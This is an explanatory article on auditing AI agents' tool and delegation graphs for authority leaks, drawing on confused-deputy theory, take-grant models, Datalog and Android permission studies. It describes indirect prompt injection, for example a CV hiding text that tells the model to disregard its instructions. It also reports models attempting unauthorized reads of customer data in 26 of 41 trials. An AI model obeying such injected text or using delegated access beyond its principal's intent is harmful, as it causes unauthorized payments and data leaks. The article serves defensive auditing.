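# Auditing the tool and permission graphs of language-model agents for authority leaks

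## Agents, tools and the difference between permission and authority

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model selects actions and ordinary software carries them out. The software around the model, called the framework, turns some of the model's text into function calls that search a mailbox, change a database record or pay a bill. Each function the agent can call is a *tool*. The tools run with access rights that belong to a user or a company, while the agent reads emails, web pages and documents that almost anyone can write. An outsider can therefore sometimes make the agent do something that nobody gave the outsider the right to do. A path that makes this possible is an *authority leak*, and an audit searches an agent system for such paths, preferably before the system goes into use.

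The number of agent tools has grown fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The fault is much older than agents, and programmers encountered it in a compiler in the 1970s.

### One turn of an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize this week's invoices from an inbox. The framework first assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and each tool's name, purpose and expected arguments. The model then returns either a final answer or a proposed tool call, such as a mail search for "invoice". The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so the framework looks up the function, runs it, appends the output to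 the context and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineering post, describes this cycle for the company's coding agent, where it repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code.

The access right enters when the framework runs the tool and the mail server receives a credential that the application already held, such as a token for the user's whole account. The model supplies only the argument values. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Stochastic Deputy* that these values depend on everything in the context, including text that earlier calls brought in. A tool call thus combines the application's access right with a target supplied by the model.

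Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for programs called servers to offer tools to agents. The main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post from July 2026. The application that runs the agent connects to each server, requests its list of tools, and merges the lists into one registry for the model, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Tools from one company's mail server and another company's payment server can end up in the same registry, though neither company planned for the other. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on the context alone. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but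 does not require it.

An agent can also start or call another agent, a *subagent*, to do part of its task. Anthropic lists subagents for focused subtasks among the features of its agent software. What a subagent may do depends on the tools and credentials it receives, and frameworks differ in what they pass on.

Tool results arrive in the same stream of text as the instructions, and attackers exploit this. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone with no direct access to the agent hides instructions in content that the agent will read during a legitimate task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model's output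 follows the hidden text, the candidate's data has worked as a command. Where the system also has tools, David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them.

### Permission and authority

The candidate has no account on the recruiter's system, so a table of access rights would not list them, but they can still change who gets an interview. They have authority without permission, a distinction that Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro drew in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). A *permission* is an access right that a program or person holds directly. *Authority* covers every effect that a program or person can cause, whether directly or through permitted interactions with others.

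In their example, Alice may read a file and send messages to Bob, who may not read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he has authority to read the file without ever gaining permission, and nobody has broken a rule. Bob's authority requires both the arrangement of permissions (Alice can read the file and message Bob) and Alice's behavior.

A list of permissions is therefore not enough for an audit. It is much easier to obtain than a list of authorities, which requires assumptions about how each program behaves. If an auditor assumes that every program might pass on anything it can, the answer to whether a program has a given authority is either "no" or "maybe". Knowing what the programs actually do can change some of the "maybe" answers to "no".

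### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Engineers wanted it to record which language features people used, in a file there called STAT, so they gave the compiler a license to write files in its home directory.
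2. The same directory held BILL, the company's billing records.
3. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed the name of the billing file.
4. The compiler passed that name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's rights, found the license, and opened the file. Debugging output overwrote the billing records.

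The compiler had permission to write to BILL and used it for a user who did not. This makes the compiler a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that someone induces to use its rights for a person who lacks them.

The obvious repairs do not work well. The compiler could refuse to write output to any file in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to send output there, and the directory name did not yet exist when programmers wrote the output code. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and might gain more. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler received its license. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program choose which of its two sources of rights to use, but some applications soon needed more than two.

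The problem is in step 4. The compiler had the user's rights for writing the user's output and its own license for writing the statistics, but a request to open a file could not specify which applied. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this *ambient authority*, meaning rights that apply to whatever a program does, without the program choosing which right a request uses. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open for anyone recognized as entitled. The operating system checked whether the compiler had any right that covered BILL. The request would have failed if the compiler had been able to make it using only the user's rights.

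Hardy's preferred remedy was the *capability* (not in the sense of a model's skill), an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes the copying program two names, so the program needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files first and passes them to the copying program, which needs no other access. Under the second arrangement, a Tymshare user would have needed a writable reference to BILL to direct the compiler's output there, and had none. Capabilities make this confusion avoidable but don't rule it out. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works has the same problem again.

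Tool calls often have the same structure as Hardy's file request. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, considers an agent with a tool that changes the account that receives a merchant's money. The model supplies an account number and the application supplies the payment key. A format check will reject a malformed number but accept an attacker's well-formed one. Checking the caller's credential does not necessarily help either, because the credential is the deputy's own. Baig and colleagues describe the same problem in software that serves many hotels. If an agent works for an operator entitled to a whole portfolio, a request for the wrong hotel in that portfolio is valid.

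### Why an agent is harder to secure than a compiler

Hardy's attacker had to run the compiler and type into a field meant for file names, whereas an agent's attacker may never use the agent directly and can put the request in an email for it to find. Baig and colleagues add that the model receives instructions and data through a single channel and does not select actions deterministically, neither of which was true of the compiler.

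Databases once had a similar problem with commands and data sharing a single channel. Engineers solved it with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database never executes the data. David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, since they only predict the next token from all the text so far, and describes them as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can mark untrusted passages and train models to prioritize the developer's instructions. Surapani and colleagues accept that such training lowers the rate of unauthorized proposals, but they do not accept that it can serve as enforcement.

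Researchers disagree about how much of Hardy's remedy still works for language-model agents. Baig and colleagues hold that the single channel defeats it, because a deputy with the right references must still use each for its proper purpose. Surapani and colleagues write that a strict capability design removes the confused deputy altogether. Both positions seem too strong. Capabilities limit the damage because an injected email cannot give an agent a reference it does not hold. But the email can still influence which of its existing references the agent uses, whereas the compiler's code would have fixed which reference received the debugging output.

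The second property weakens testing. In part of their experiments, Baig and colleagues gave models a plausible pretext for reading another customer's data. The models attempted the read in 26 of 41 trials, and the server's check, which worked as designed, allowed all 26. The 15 trials without an attempt don't guarantee that the next trial will go the same way. Even 300 independent trials without a failure would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A service that handles 10,000 requests a day could still have about 100 failures daily at that rate. Attackers also choose their wording, so the failure rate under attack can be far higher than in a test.

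### Authority leaks, and the policy that defines them

An authority leak is a path by which someone can cause an effect, or obtain data, that the intended policy does not grant them. Hardy described one form, the misused deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, describes it this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The person who misuses the deputy can be an authenticated user. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a logged-in employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work.

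A leak can also come from a delegate that has more permissions than its task needs, such as a subagent that only has to summarize documents but can also edit them. Nothing visible goes wrong until someone takes control of the subagent or one of its tools, and then the damage extends to everything those permissions cover. An auditor can find the excess without evidence of an attack by comparing the delegate's permissions with its task.

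The remaining form is the hardest to see in a list of permissions, because each entry looks fine on its own. Many assistants need both a tool that reads confidential files and one that sends email, but an assistant with both can send a confidential file outside the company. Surapani and colleagues add that an assistant can cause harm without sending anything, because combining a calendar, location data and contacts may reveal a relationship that no single tool disclosed.

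The three forms often occur together. Surapani and colleagues work through a path in which a user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. One message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance subagent but drops the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

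Whether any such path is a leak depends on what its owner intended, which can't be determined from the software alone. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy as one that has a right and exercises it as a consequence of a request from a user who lacks it. The overwriting of BILL fits this definition, but so does the compiler's routine update of STAT, which Tymshare wanted, assuming that ordinary users could not write to that file either. An audit therefore needs, before it starts, a policy that states who should be able to cause what.

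Agent systems do not produce such a policy automatically. "Triage these tickets" expresses a goal, and a standard access scope such as `files.read` does not specify the purpose, the relevant documents or the permitted recipients, as Surapani and colleagues observe. A table of which person may use which resource would settle the salary case but would not stop the confidential file from leaving by email, because the table allows both reading the file and sending email. The policy also has to cover what may influence each action and where data may flow. For example, it might let the sender of an email affect the wording of a summary but never the payee of a transfer. People have to write the policy, or at least settle its contents, outside the model's reach. Mellafe Zuvic argues that an injected message that can change the account number in a proposed payment could also change a list of approved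 accounts that the model drew up.

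## Computing who can cause what

An auditor can read what a system should allow in its written policy, but has to compute what the system actually allows, because a leak usually runs through several programs and no single permission describes it. The auditor draws an *authority graph*, whose edges show how influence, data or rights can pass between people, agents, tools, data and identities, and then follows the edges to find everything that a given person or document can reach.

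For example, a company might use an assistant to process invoices. Anyone can send email to the assistant's inbox, but outsiders have no other permissions. A reader subagent reads the inbox and reports to an *orchestrator*, the agent that divides and assigns the work. The orchestrator has two tools, `read_contracts` and `send_mail`, and can message a finance subagent, the only agent with the `pay` tool. Company policy forbids outsiders from causing a payment, causing the assistant to send mail, or obtaining the text of the contracts.

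### Drawing the graph

The nodes are people, content stores (an inbox, a web page, an agent's saved notes), agents, tools, credentials and data. Six kinds of edge connect them.

| Edge | Example | What can pass |
|---|---|---|
| writes to | outsider → inbox | text |
| is read by | inbox → reader | text |
| sends messages to | reader → orchestrator | text, sometimes references to files or tools |
| may call | finance subagent → `pay` | the arguments, and so the effect |
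| acts as | finance subagent → the company's bank login | every right of that identity |
| may change the policy of | coding agent → its own settings file | any right the new settings could allow |

Each edge points the way influence travels. The inbox edge therefore runs from the inbox to the reader, even though the reader makes the request. An auditor who draws arrows by who calls whom will have the reader pointing at the inbox, and will find nothing downstream of the outsider except the inbox itself. (How to extract the edges from real code is a matter for the section on static audits.)

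Surapani and colleagues describe a delegation graph, which records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can flow. Tools and their data appear in both. The inbox, for example, is both a resource that the reader needs a right to open and a source of text from strangers. Surapani and colleagues evaluate the two graphs together at each tool call, but an audit before deployment has to merge them, because the path from the outsider to `pay` starts as a flow of content and ends with the use of a right.

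A graph of delegations alone shows only who has permission to act. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) builds an authorization graph for agents from relations such as "owner of" and "delegate of", so that checking a permission means searching for a path. The design handles recursive delegation, as when a developer's coding agent passes a task to a ticketing agent, and it can attach conditions such as an expiry time to an edge. A query on such a graph can establish that the finance subagent may pay on the company's behalf, but not whose email prompted the payment.

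### How new edges appear

A graph drawn on Monday may be wrong by Tuesday, since agents start subagents, pass each other references and edit settings. The auditor needs rules for which edges can appear later. Capability systems have unusually simple ones. Spiessens and Van Roy, in *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems*, list four ways in which a program can come to hold a reference:

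- *Initial conditions*: the program holds the reference when the analysis starts, as the orchestrator holds `send_mail`.
- *Parenthood*: a program that creates another program gets access to it.
- *Endowment*: the creator gives the new program some of its own references, and chooses which.
- *Introduction*, which they call invocation: Alice passes Carol a reference to Bob in a message, which she can do only if she already has access to both. Carol can also call Alice and receive the reference to Bob as the answer.

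Miller and Shapiro summarize the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no path joins two parts of the graph, none can ever form, because nothing in the graph can introduce one part to the other. An auditor can therefore bound all future access by searching the present graph.

Few agent deployments obey these rules strictly. Spiessens and Van Roy call authority that arrives by any other route "ambient". For example, a subagent that can run shell commands may find an access token in the machine's environment that nobody passed to it. The search still works if the auditor includes every such route as an initial condition. If the auditor misses one, a negative result is unreliable.

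### Why no algorithm covers every system

Other systems have richer rules for changing permissions, which can make the question undecidable. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modeled permissions as a table, the *access matrix*, with a row for each subject (such as a process), a column for each object (such as a file) and a set of rights in each cell. Commands change the table by checking for certain rights and, if they are present, carrying out a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it.

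In their definition, a starting table leaks a right if some sequence of commands could enter that right in a cell that did not hold it before. This is broader than an authority leak, because any system that allows sharing leaks in this sense. They therefore advise deleting trusted subjects from the table before running the test. The same advice applies to agents, because every system fails the test if a company's administrator is left in as a possible attacker.

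They then showed that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a right leaks. The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, out of permissions:

1. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject. Each subject has the right "own" over the next, which puts the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject under the reading head.
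3. Each possible move becomes a command. The command checks for the right state and symbol, deletes them, and enters the new ones. If the head runs off the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject.
4. The right named after the machine's final state enters the table exactly when the machine reaches that state.

A general test for leaks would therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

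Restricting the commands can make the question decidable. Without commands that create anything, it is *PSPACE-complete*, which in practice suggests exponential time in the worst case. If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time for any fixed set of commands. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected an error in a supporting proof about these one-operation systems. But the one-operation limit is severe, since creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. Harrison and colleagues themselves called such systems "not terribly realistic".

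The main result, a 1976 theorem by Harrison and colleagues, leaves open whether someone can decide if a particular system is safe, as they noted at the time. People often misread it as saying that nobody can ever decide this for any system. Miller and Shapiro object that the theorem only shows how easy it is to design rules that make safety undecidable, and they count at least three protection systems with decidable safety.

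### The take-grant model

The take-grant model is one such particular system. According to Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, researchers developed it in response to the undecidability result, to see what they could compute once they had fixed the rules. Its graph has active nodes, called subjects, and passive nodes, called objects. Labels on the edges name rights, and two of the rights, *take* and *grant*, govern how the others spread. Only a subject can apply a rule, and there are four:

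- *Take*: if x has the take right over y, and y has some right over z, then x can acquire that right over z.
- *Grant*: if x has the grant right over y, and x has some right over z, then x can give y that right over z.
- *Create*: x can create a new node and hold any rights over it.
- *Remove*: x can delete any of its own rights over y.

Suppose every node is a subject. Then x can eventually obtain a right over z if and only if some node already has that right, and a chain of take and grant edges connects x to that node. The direction of the edges does not matter, which is surprising at first. Suppose Alice can take from Bob, and Alice can read a file. The only edge between them seems to let rights flow from Bob to Alice. But if both cooperate, Bob can get the file too:

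1. Bob creates a new node N, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Alice takes from Bob the right to grant to N.
3. Alice grants N the right to read the file.
4. Bob takes that right from N.

An auditor working by eye would probably miss this. The conditions are longer when the graph has passive nodes, but an algorithm can still check them in time proportional to the number of nodes plus edges. Lipton and Snyder published an early version of this algorithm in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977).

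Spiessens and Van Roy explain why the test takes so little computation. No rule requires a right to be absent, so giving up a right can't help anyone gain another, and the test can ignore *remove*. One extra node for each original subject is also enough to let rights spread as far as they ever will, whereas the Turing machine construction needs an unlimited supply of new subjects.

The take and grant rules transfer rights, but an email transfers only text. Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* has separate rules for information. Under the *post* rule, if one subject can write to a node and another can read it, information can flow from the writer to the reader. Under the *pass* rule, a subject that can read one node and write to another can carry information from the first to the second. The outsider's email gets to the reader subagent by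 *post*, and from the inbox to the orchestrator by *pass*. Bishop assumes that every possible transfer has happened, because the graph records only rights, not which messages anyone sent.

Snyder also asked how many subjects must act before a right can spread, and called the smallest number the conspiracy. This measure might help an auditor rank findings, because an attack that needs one manipulated agent is probably easier than one that needs four. Snyder defined theft so that the owner of a right cannot grant it to others but can take part in other steps, because someone could trick the owner into them, roughly as happened with Hardy's compiler.

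### Choosing a model for an audit

Because the problem is undecidable, an auditor has two options, according to Spiessens and Van Roy. The auditor can keep a model that can express any program, limit the computing time, and report a possible breach whenever the time runs out. Or the auditor can simplify the system, as the take-grant model does, until an exact answer takes little computation, but that answer is exact only for the simplified system.

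For agents, the simplified model seems the better start, because administrators often change tools and settings and the auditor will want to repeat the calculation after each change. This choice also affects how the auditor handles rules that the model can't express. Suppose a company blocks `send_mail` whenever the orchestrator's context contains confidential text. The call is then allowed only when confidential text is absent, and simplified models can't express that kind of condition. The auditor can leave the condition out and assume that the call is always possible. The result is an *over-approximation*, a model that includes every possible path and also some that never occur.

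Spiessens and Van Roy's running example shows how coarse the take-grant model is. Alice wants Bob to use Carol's services temporarily, so she gives him a caretaker that forwards his requests to Carol until Alice switches it off. The caretaker never gives Bob a direct reference to Carol. Take-grant can't represent this behavior, because it treats every subject as either passive or ready to pass on everything. If Bob can grant the caretaker access to himself, the model therefore has him obtaining a direct reference to Carol. Many agent systems put a similar gateway in front of a sensitive tool, and a plain take-grant analysis would report each gateway as a leak.

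Spiessens and Van Roy refine the model by describing how each subject behaves. A subject may start an exchange or only respond to one, may exchange references or data, and may give or receive. These choices combine into eight properties, and a subject can have or lack each one, which gives 256 types of behavior. They found this too crude for many patterns, so they then described behavior in terms of a subject's relations to the others it can access. Their approach lets an auditor model the area around a gateway in fine detail and the rest coarsely.

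### The calculation

When every rule only adds things, the calculation is short. It starts with whatever the outsider controls, applies every rule whose preconditions hold, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is called a *fixed point* because the rules can no longer enlarge it. In the version below, each rule has one or more preconditions and one result. A plain edge from the inbox to the reader becomes a rule with the inbox as precondition and the reader as result.

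```
function closure(start, rules):
    reached = copy of start
    queue   = copy of start
    for each rule r:
        missing[r] = number of preconditions of r
    while queue is not empty:
        x = remove one item from queue
        for each rule r that has x as a precondition:
            missing[r] = missing[r] - 1
            if missing[r] == 0 and result[r] not in reached:
                add result[r] to reached and to queue
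                because[result[r]] = r
    return reached, because
```

Each item enters the queue at most once, so the loop handles each precondition of each rule at most once. With n items, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, the loop takes O(n + mk) steps. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) gives the same bound for this procedure. A graph with 1,000 nodes and 10,000 plain edges needs about 11,000 steps for each starting point. The table `because` records which rule added each item. The auditor can follow it backwards to recover the whole path, which is more useful than a bare "reachable" because someone has to check whether the path is real.

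The same calculation fits in a few lines of *Datalog*, a database language made of if-then rules. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and".

```
passes(X, Y)   :- writes_to(X, Y).
passes(X, Y)   :- is_read_by(X, Y).
passes(X, Y)   :- sends_to(X, Y).
passes(X, Y)   :- may_call(X, Y).
passes(D, A)   :- is_read_by(D, T), may_call(A, T).
may_call(A, T) :- acts_as(A, C), may_call(C, T).
passes(A, B)   :- may_change_policy(A, B).
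may_call(B, T) :- may_change_policy(A, B), could_allow(B, T).
```

reaches(X, Y)  :- passes(X, Y).
reaches(X, Z)  :- reaches(X, Y), passes(Y, Z).
leak(X, Y)     :- reaches(X, Y), forbidden(X, Y).
```

The fifth line covers tool results. Data that a tool reads can pass to any agent that may call the tool. The sixth lets an agent call every tool open to the identity it acts as. The eighth covers the worst case for policy changes. If anyone may change B's policy, B may call any tool that a changed policy could allow. A Datalog engine applies the rules until it finds no new facts. It always stops because a finite graph yields finitely many facts.

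Some effects have more than one precondition. Suppose that logging in to an account takes a password and a one-time code, that one agent can reveal the password, and that another can reveal the code. Neither agent exposes the account alone, but an outsider who can question both can log in. Representing this takes a rule with two preconditions, which plain edges can't express. Spera proves that systems of such rules correspond exactly to Datalog without variables, and that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. Approving tools one at a time can therefore let through an unsafe combination.

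Joint preconditions can hide real leaks. For example, a rule might require influence over both the finance subagent and a second agent that approves payments before a payment can occur. But the approver might agree to a fraudulent payment simply because it looks normal, so an outsider could cause the payment by influencing only the finance subagent.

The results also need updating when the system changes. Spera considers a report that includes more than the reachable items, such as single missing capabilities that would let another rule apply without reaching anything forbidden. Recomputing this report from scratch takes on the order of n runs of the basic procedure. With a standard database technique for updating stored query results, the number of runs depends on how much the change affects, and Spera constructs a family of systems in which the saving grows in proportion to n.

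### The Serscis Access Modeller

Researchers applied this method to capability systems and networked services well before language-model agents existed. The Serscis Access Modeller takes a description of a system in a simple Java-like language and explores every way access can spread. *SERSCIS Access Modeller* (Tickner, 2011) shows a class for an airport ground handler, a firm that services aircraft between flights. The tool turns the class into Datalog rules. Under one of these rules, if someone may call the handler's turnaround method with some argument, the handler may create a task with access to that argument. The engine then computes an upper bound on behavior. If the model over-approximates the real system, anything impossible in the model is also impossible in the real system.

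The tool also has a behavior called Unknown, which performs every action open to it and represents parties whose code nobody can vouch for. Tickner added a group of competing ground handlers with this behavior, and the tool found a flaw in another service's access policy that might have let the competitors access the first handler's tasks.

IT Innovation's *SERSCIS Access Modeller* documentation recommends starting with mostly trusted behavior and then making objects unknown or adding unknown actors. Leonard, Hall-May and Surridge (2013) follow this order in *Modelling Access Propagation in Dynamic Systems*. They define how the parts should behave, record the resulting access as a baseline, and then introduce untrusted actors to see what changes. The baseline separates access that the system needs from access that appears only when someone misbehaves.

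The paper reports three cases. In a confused-deputy example, the tool detected the attack automatically. In a web-based backup service, it found a missing validation check. The third case is the most instructive for auditors. The researchers had modeled a system of proxy certificates, which let one program act for another, and then found that a software library did not follow the relevant internet standard precisely. When they added the library's actual behavior to the model, the certificate design proved unsafe with that library. The model's logic was sound, but it had relied on the false assumption that the library followed the standard. These cases show that the method can find design faults, but they are too few to show how often it raises false alarms.

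### Treating the language model as an unknown program

In an authority graph for agents, the language model is the obvious candidate for Unknown behavior. The auditor assumes that an agent may forward anything it reads to anyone it can message, and may use any tool it holds with any arguments. This assumption applies even to a well-trained model that refuses most injected instructions, because the auditor can't derive the model's behavior from its code, and that behavior can change from one run to the next. Surapani and colleagues likewise do not treat the orchestrator as inherently trusted.

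The assumption also has a practical advantage. A "no" under it does not depend on which model the agent uses, so unlike a "no" based on a measured refusal rate, it still holds after a model upgrade or the invention of a new attack phrase.

This calculation can produce many false alarms. If one orchestrator reads every source and holds every tool, the calculation will report a path from every source to every tool. Those paths do exist in the graph, and they show that the design has no internal boundaries, but the auditor still can't tell which of 200 reported paths to worry about. Miller and Shapiro argue that earlier security researchers made a related mistake. Because they treated every program as hostile, they overlooked programs whose purpose is to limit access, and wrongly concluded that capability systems could not enforce certain policies.

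Ordinary code is the best place to recover precision. If `send_mail` runs code that rejects any address outside the company, the auditor can leave out the edge from `send_mail` to outside mailboxes. Other checks only narrow an edge. If software between the reader and the orchestrator lets through only an invoice number and an amount, the outsider can no longer send instructions that way but still chooses the amount, so the edge has to stay. The auditor should not delete an edge just because the model has been told to ignore suspicious emails.

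Even the most pessimistic settings don't guarantee a complete answer, because the calculation covers only the edges in the graph. Miller and Shapiro leave aside covert channels, in which programs communicate by indirect means such as timing, and an authority graph drawn from tools and messages omits them too.

### The invoice assistant, computed

The facts for the invoice assistant are as follows. `outside_mail` stands for mailboxes outside the company, including the outsider's own.

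```
writes_to(outsider, inbox).
is_read_by(inbox, reader).
sends_to(reader, orchestrator).
sends_to(orchestrator, finance).
may_call(orchestrator, read_contracts).
may_call(orchestrator, send_mail).
may_call(finance, pay).
is_read_by(contracts, read_contracts).
writes_to(send_mail, outside_mail).
is_read_by(outside_mail, outsider).

forbidden(outsider, pay).
forbidden(outsider, send_mail).
forbidden(contracts, outsider).
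```

Two runs are enough, one from the outsider and one from the contracts. The table lists what each round adds.

| Round | Starting from `outsider` | Starting from `contracts` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `inbox` | `read_contracts`, `orchestrator` |
| 2 | `reader` | `finance`, `send_mail` |
| 3 | `orchestrator` | `pay`, `outside_mail` |
| 4 | `finance`, `read_contracts`, `send_mail` | `outsider` |
| 5 | `pay`, `outside_mail` | `inbox` |
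| 6 | nothing new | `reader` |
| 7 | | nothing new |

All three forbidden pairs appear. The outsider reaches `send_mail` in round 4 and `pay` in round 5, and the contracts reach the outsider in round 4 of their own run. The recorded paths are:

- outsider → inbox → reader → orchestrator → finance → `pay`
- outsider → inbox → reader → orchestrator → `send_mail`
- contracts → orchestrator → `send_mail` → outside mail → outsider

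No agent on these paths exceeds its permissions. The finance subagent is allowed to pay, the orchestrator is allowed to read contracts and send mail, and the outsider is allowed to write to the inbox. The path from the contracts does not include the inbox, so the orchestrator could send a contract to the wrong person without any attack. The outsider also reaches the orchestrator and may be able to trigger that mail deliberately.

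The facts leave out the tasks that the orchestrator sends to the reader and the answers that the finance subagent sends back. Adding those two edges changes none of the three results.

Deleting the line `sends_to(orchestrator, finance)` removes the leak from the outsider to `pay`. Rerunning the calculation from the outsider now adds only `read_contracts` and `send_mail` in round 4, and only `outside_mail` in round 5. Nothing else leads to the finance subagent, so neither it nor `pay` enters the set. The other two paths don't use the deleted edge and are unchanged. But the assistant can no longer pay legitimate invoices, so a usable repair has to narrow what passes along the edge. The section on narrowing delegated authority does this for the same assistant.

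## What Android permission studies found

In the early 2010s, researchers searched Android phones for paths like the one from the outsider to `pay` in the invoice assistant. A phone runs apps from many developers, each app has its own permissions, and apps can send requests to one another. The researchers measured real products. Others later retested some of their tools and often got worse results than the original papers reported.

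### How Android checks a permission

An Android app's manifest file lists the permissions the app requests. In the versions these studies examined, users saw the list at installation and could only accept all of it or cancel. Since Android 6, apps ask for sensitive permissions while they run. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) counted 134 permissions in Android 2.2. The mildest permissions cover actions that might annoy the user, such as changing the wallpaper. "Dangerous" permissions cover private data and actions that cost money, such as sending text messages. In practice, only preinstalled apps can get the most powerful permissions, such as the right to delete other apps.

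An app consists of components, and its developer can make a component public so that other apps can call it. Some components show a screen, some run in the background, some react to announcements from the system or other apps, and some are databases. Apps call each other's components by sending messages called *intents*. A developer can use the manifest or the component's code to require the sender to have a certain permission.

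Suppose a public component sends text messages on request, and its developer does not require callers to hold a permission. Android checks whether the app containing the component may send text messages, but it does not check the app that made the request. The same arrangement let Hardy's compiler overwrite the billing file.

### Permissions that apps request but never use

The simplest audit compares the permissions an app requests with those its code needs. Felt, Chin and colleagues wrote a tool called Stowaway to do this, but first they had to find out which functions need which permissions. Android's documentation listed permissions for only 78 functions, and 6 of those entries turned out to be wrong. The researchers modified Android to log every permission check, ran generated tests on 85 percent of its programming interface, and found 1,259 functions with checks.

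Stowaway finds the protected operations in an app's code, looks up the permissions they need, and reports any other permissions the app requests. It flagged 323 of 900 apps (36 percent), most of which had only one unnecessary permission. In a separate sample of 40 apps, which the researchers also checked by hand, Stowaway reported 42 unnecessary permissions, of which 3 (7 percent) were false alarms. All three errors came from gaps in the list of functions it uses to look up permissions. Two apps ran shell commands that needed a permission, and one displayed a web page that requested the phone's location.

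When Stowaway cannot determine which operation an app performs on a database, it treats the permissions for every possible operation as necessary. This over-approximation hides unnecessary permissions, whereas in a search for leaks it would raise false alarms. Felt and colleagues did not measure how many unnecessary permissions Stowaway missed.

Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81 percent opened the phone's standard camera app to take the picture. Only the camera app needs the permission in that case. These developers confused permission with authority, since their apps could already obtain pictures through the camera app.

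### Apps that act for other apps

A malicious app can use the same kind of help. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, also 2011) examined 872 apps and found that 320 (37 percent) had both sensitive permissions and a public component that could run in the background. This combination makes a leak possible but doesn't show that one exists.

The researchers therefore examined the 16 apps that came with Android 2.2, of which 11 had the risky combination. They traced calls from public components to protected functions and wrote test attacks for the paths they found. The attacks worked on 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the apps. In one of these apps, Settings, on-screen buttons sent messages to a component that switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off. The component accepted the same messages from any app. The path-finding tool could not follow some common kinds of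 indirect calls, so it probably missed other attacks.

Grace, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Systematic Detection of Capability Leaks in Stock Android Smartphones*, handled many of those indirect calls with a tool named Woodpecker. (By "capability" they mean a permission, not an unforgeable reference.) They examined the preinstalled apps on eight phones from HTC, Motorola, Samsung and Google, and looked for leaks of 13 permissions. Woodpecker works in four steps:

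1. It finds the possible paths from each public component to a function that needs one of the permissions. If a call could lead to several pieces of code, it includes them all.
2. It adds connections that run through Android itself. For example, an app asks Android to start a new thread, and Android then calls another part of the app.
3. It follows the values of variables along each path and discards paths whose conditions contradict each other.
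4. It clears a path if the code checks the caller's permission before making the protected call.

Of the 13 permissions studied, 11 leaked on at least one phone, meaning that an app with no permissions could use them. The HTC EVO 4G leaked eight, including the permissions to record audio and send text messages. Google's two phones leaked only one each.

The third and fourth steps made the results usable. For the text-message permission, Woodpecker started with more than 8,000 possible paths on each phone. After pruning, it reported two, three and two paths on the three HTC phones, and none on the others. Grace and colleagues checked all seven paths by hand and found no false alarms. They could not count missed leaks, because nobody had a complete list of real leaks.

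One leak on the Samsung Epic 4G let apps bypass a human approval. An app asked the user to confirm a factory reset. After the user agreed, another component sent a message that the selection was done, and the app erased the phone on receiving it. Any other app could send the same message and skip the confirmation screen. An agent system could have the same fault if a user's approval reaches the payment tool as a message that another agent could forge.

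Woodpecker also detected leaks through shared identities. Apps by one developer can share a user identity, and each receives all the permissions that any of them requested. HTC's messaging app could dial phone numbers this way without requesting the permission to make calls itself. An authority graph can represent this as an "acts as" edge, which also applies to agents that share a service account.

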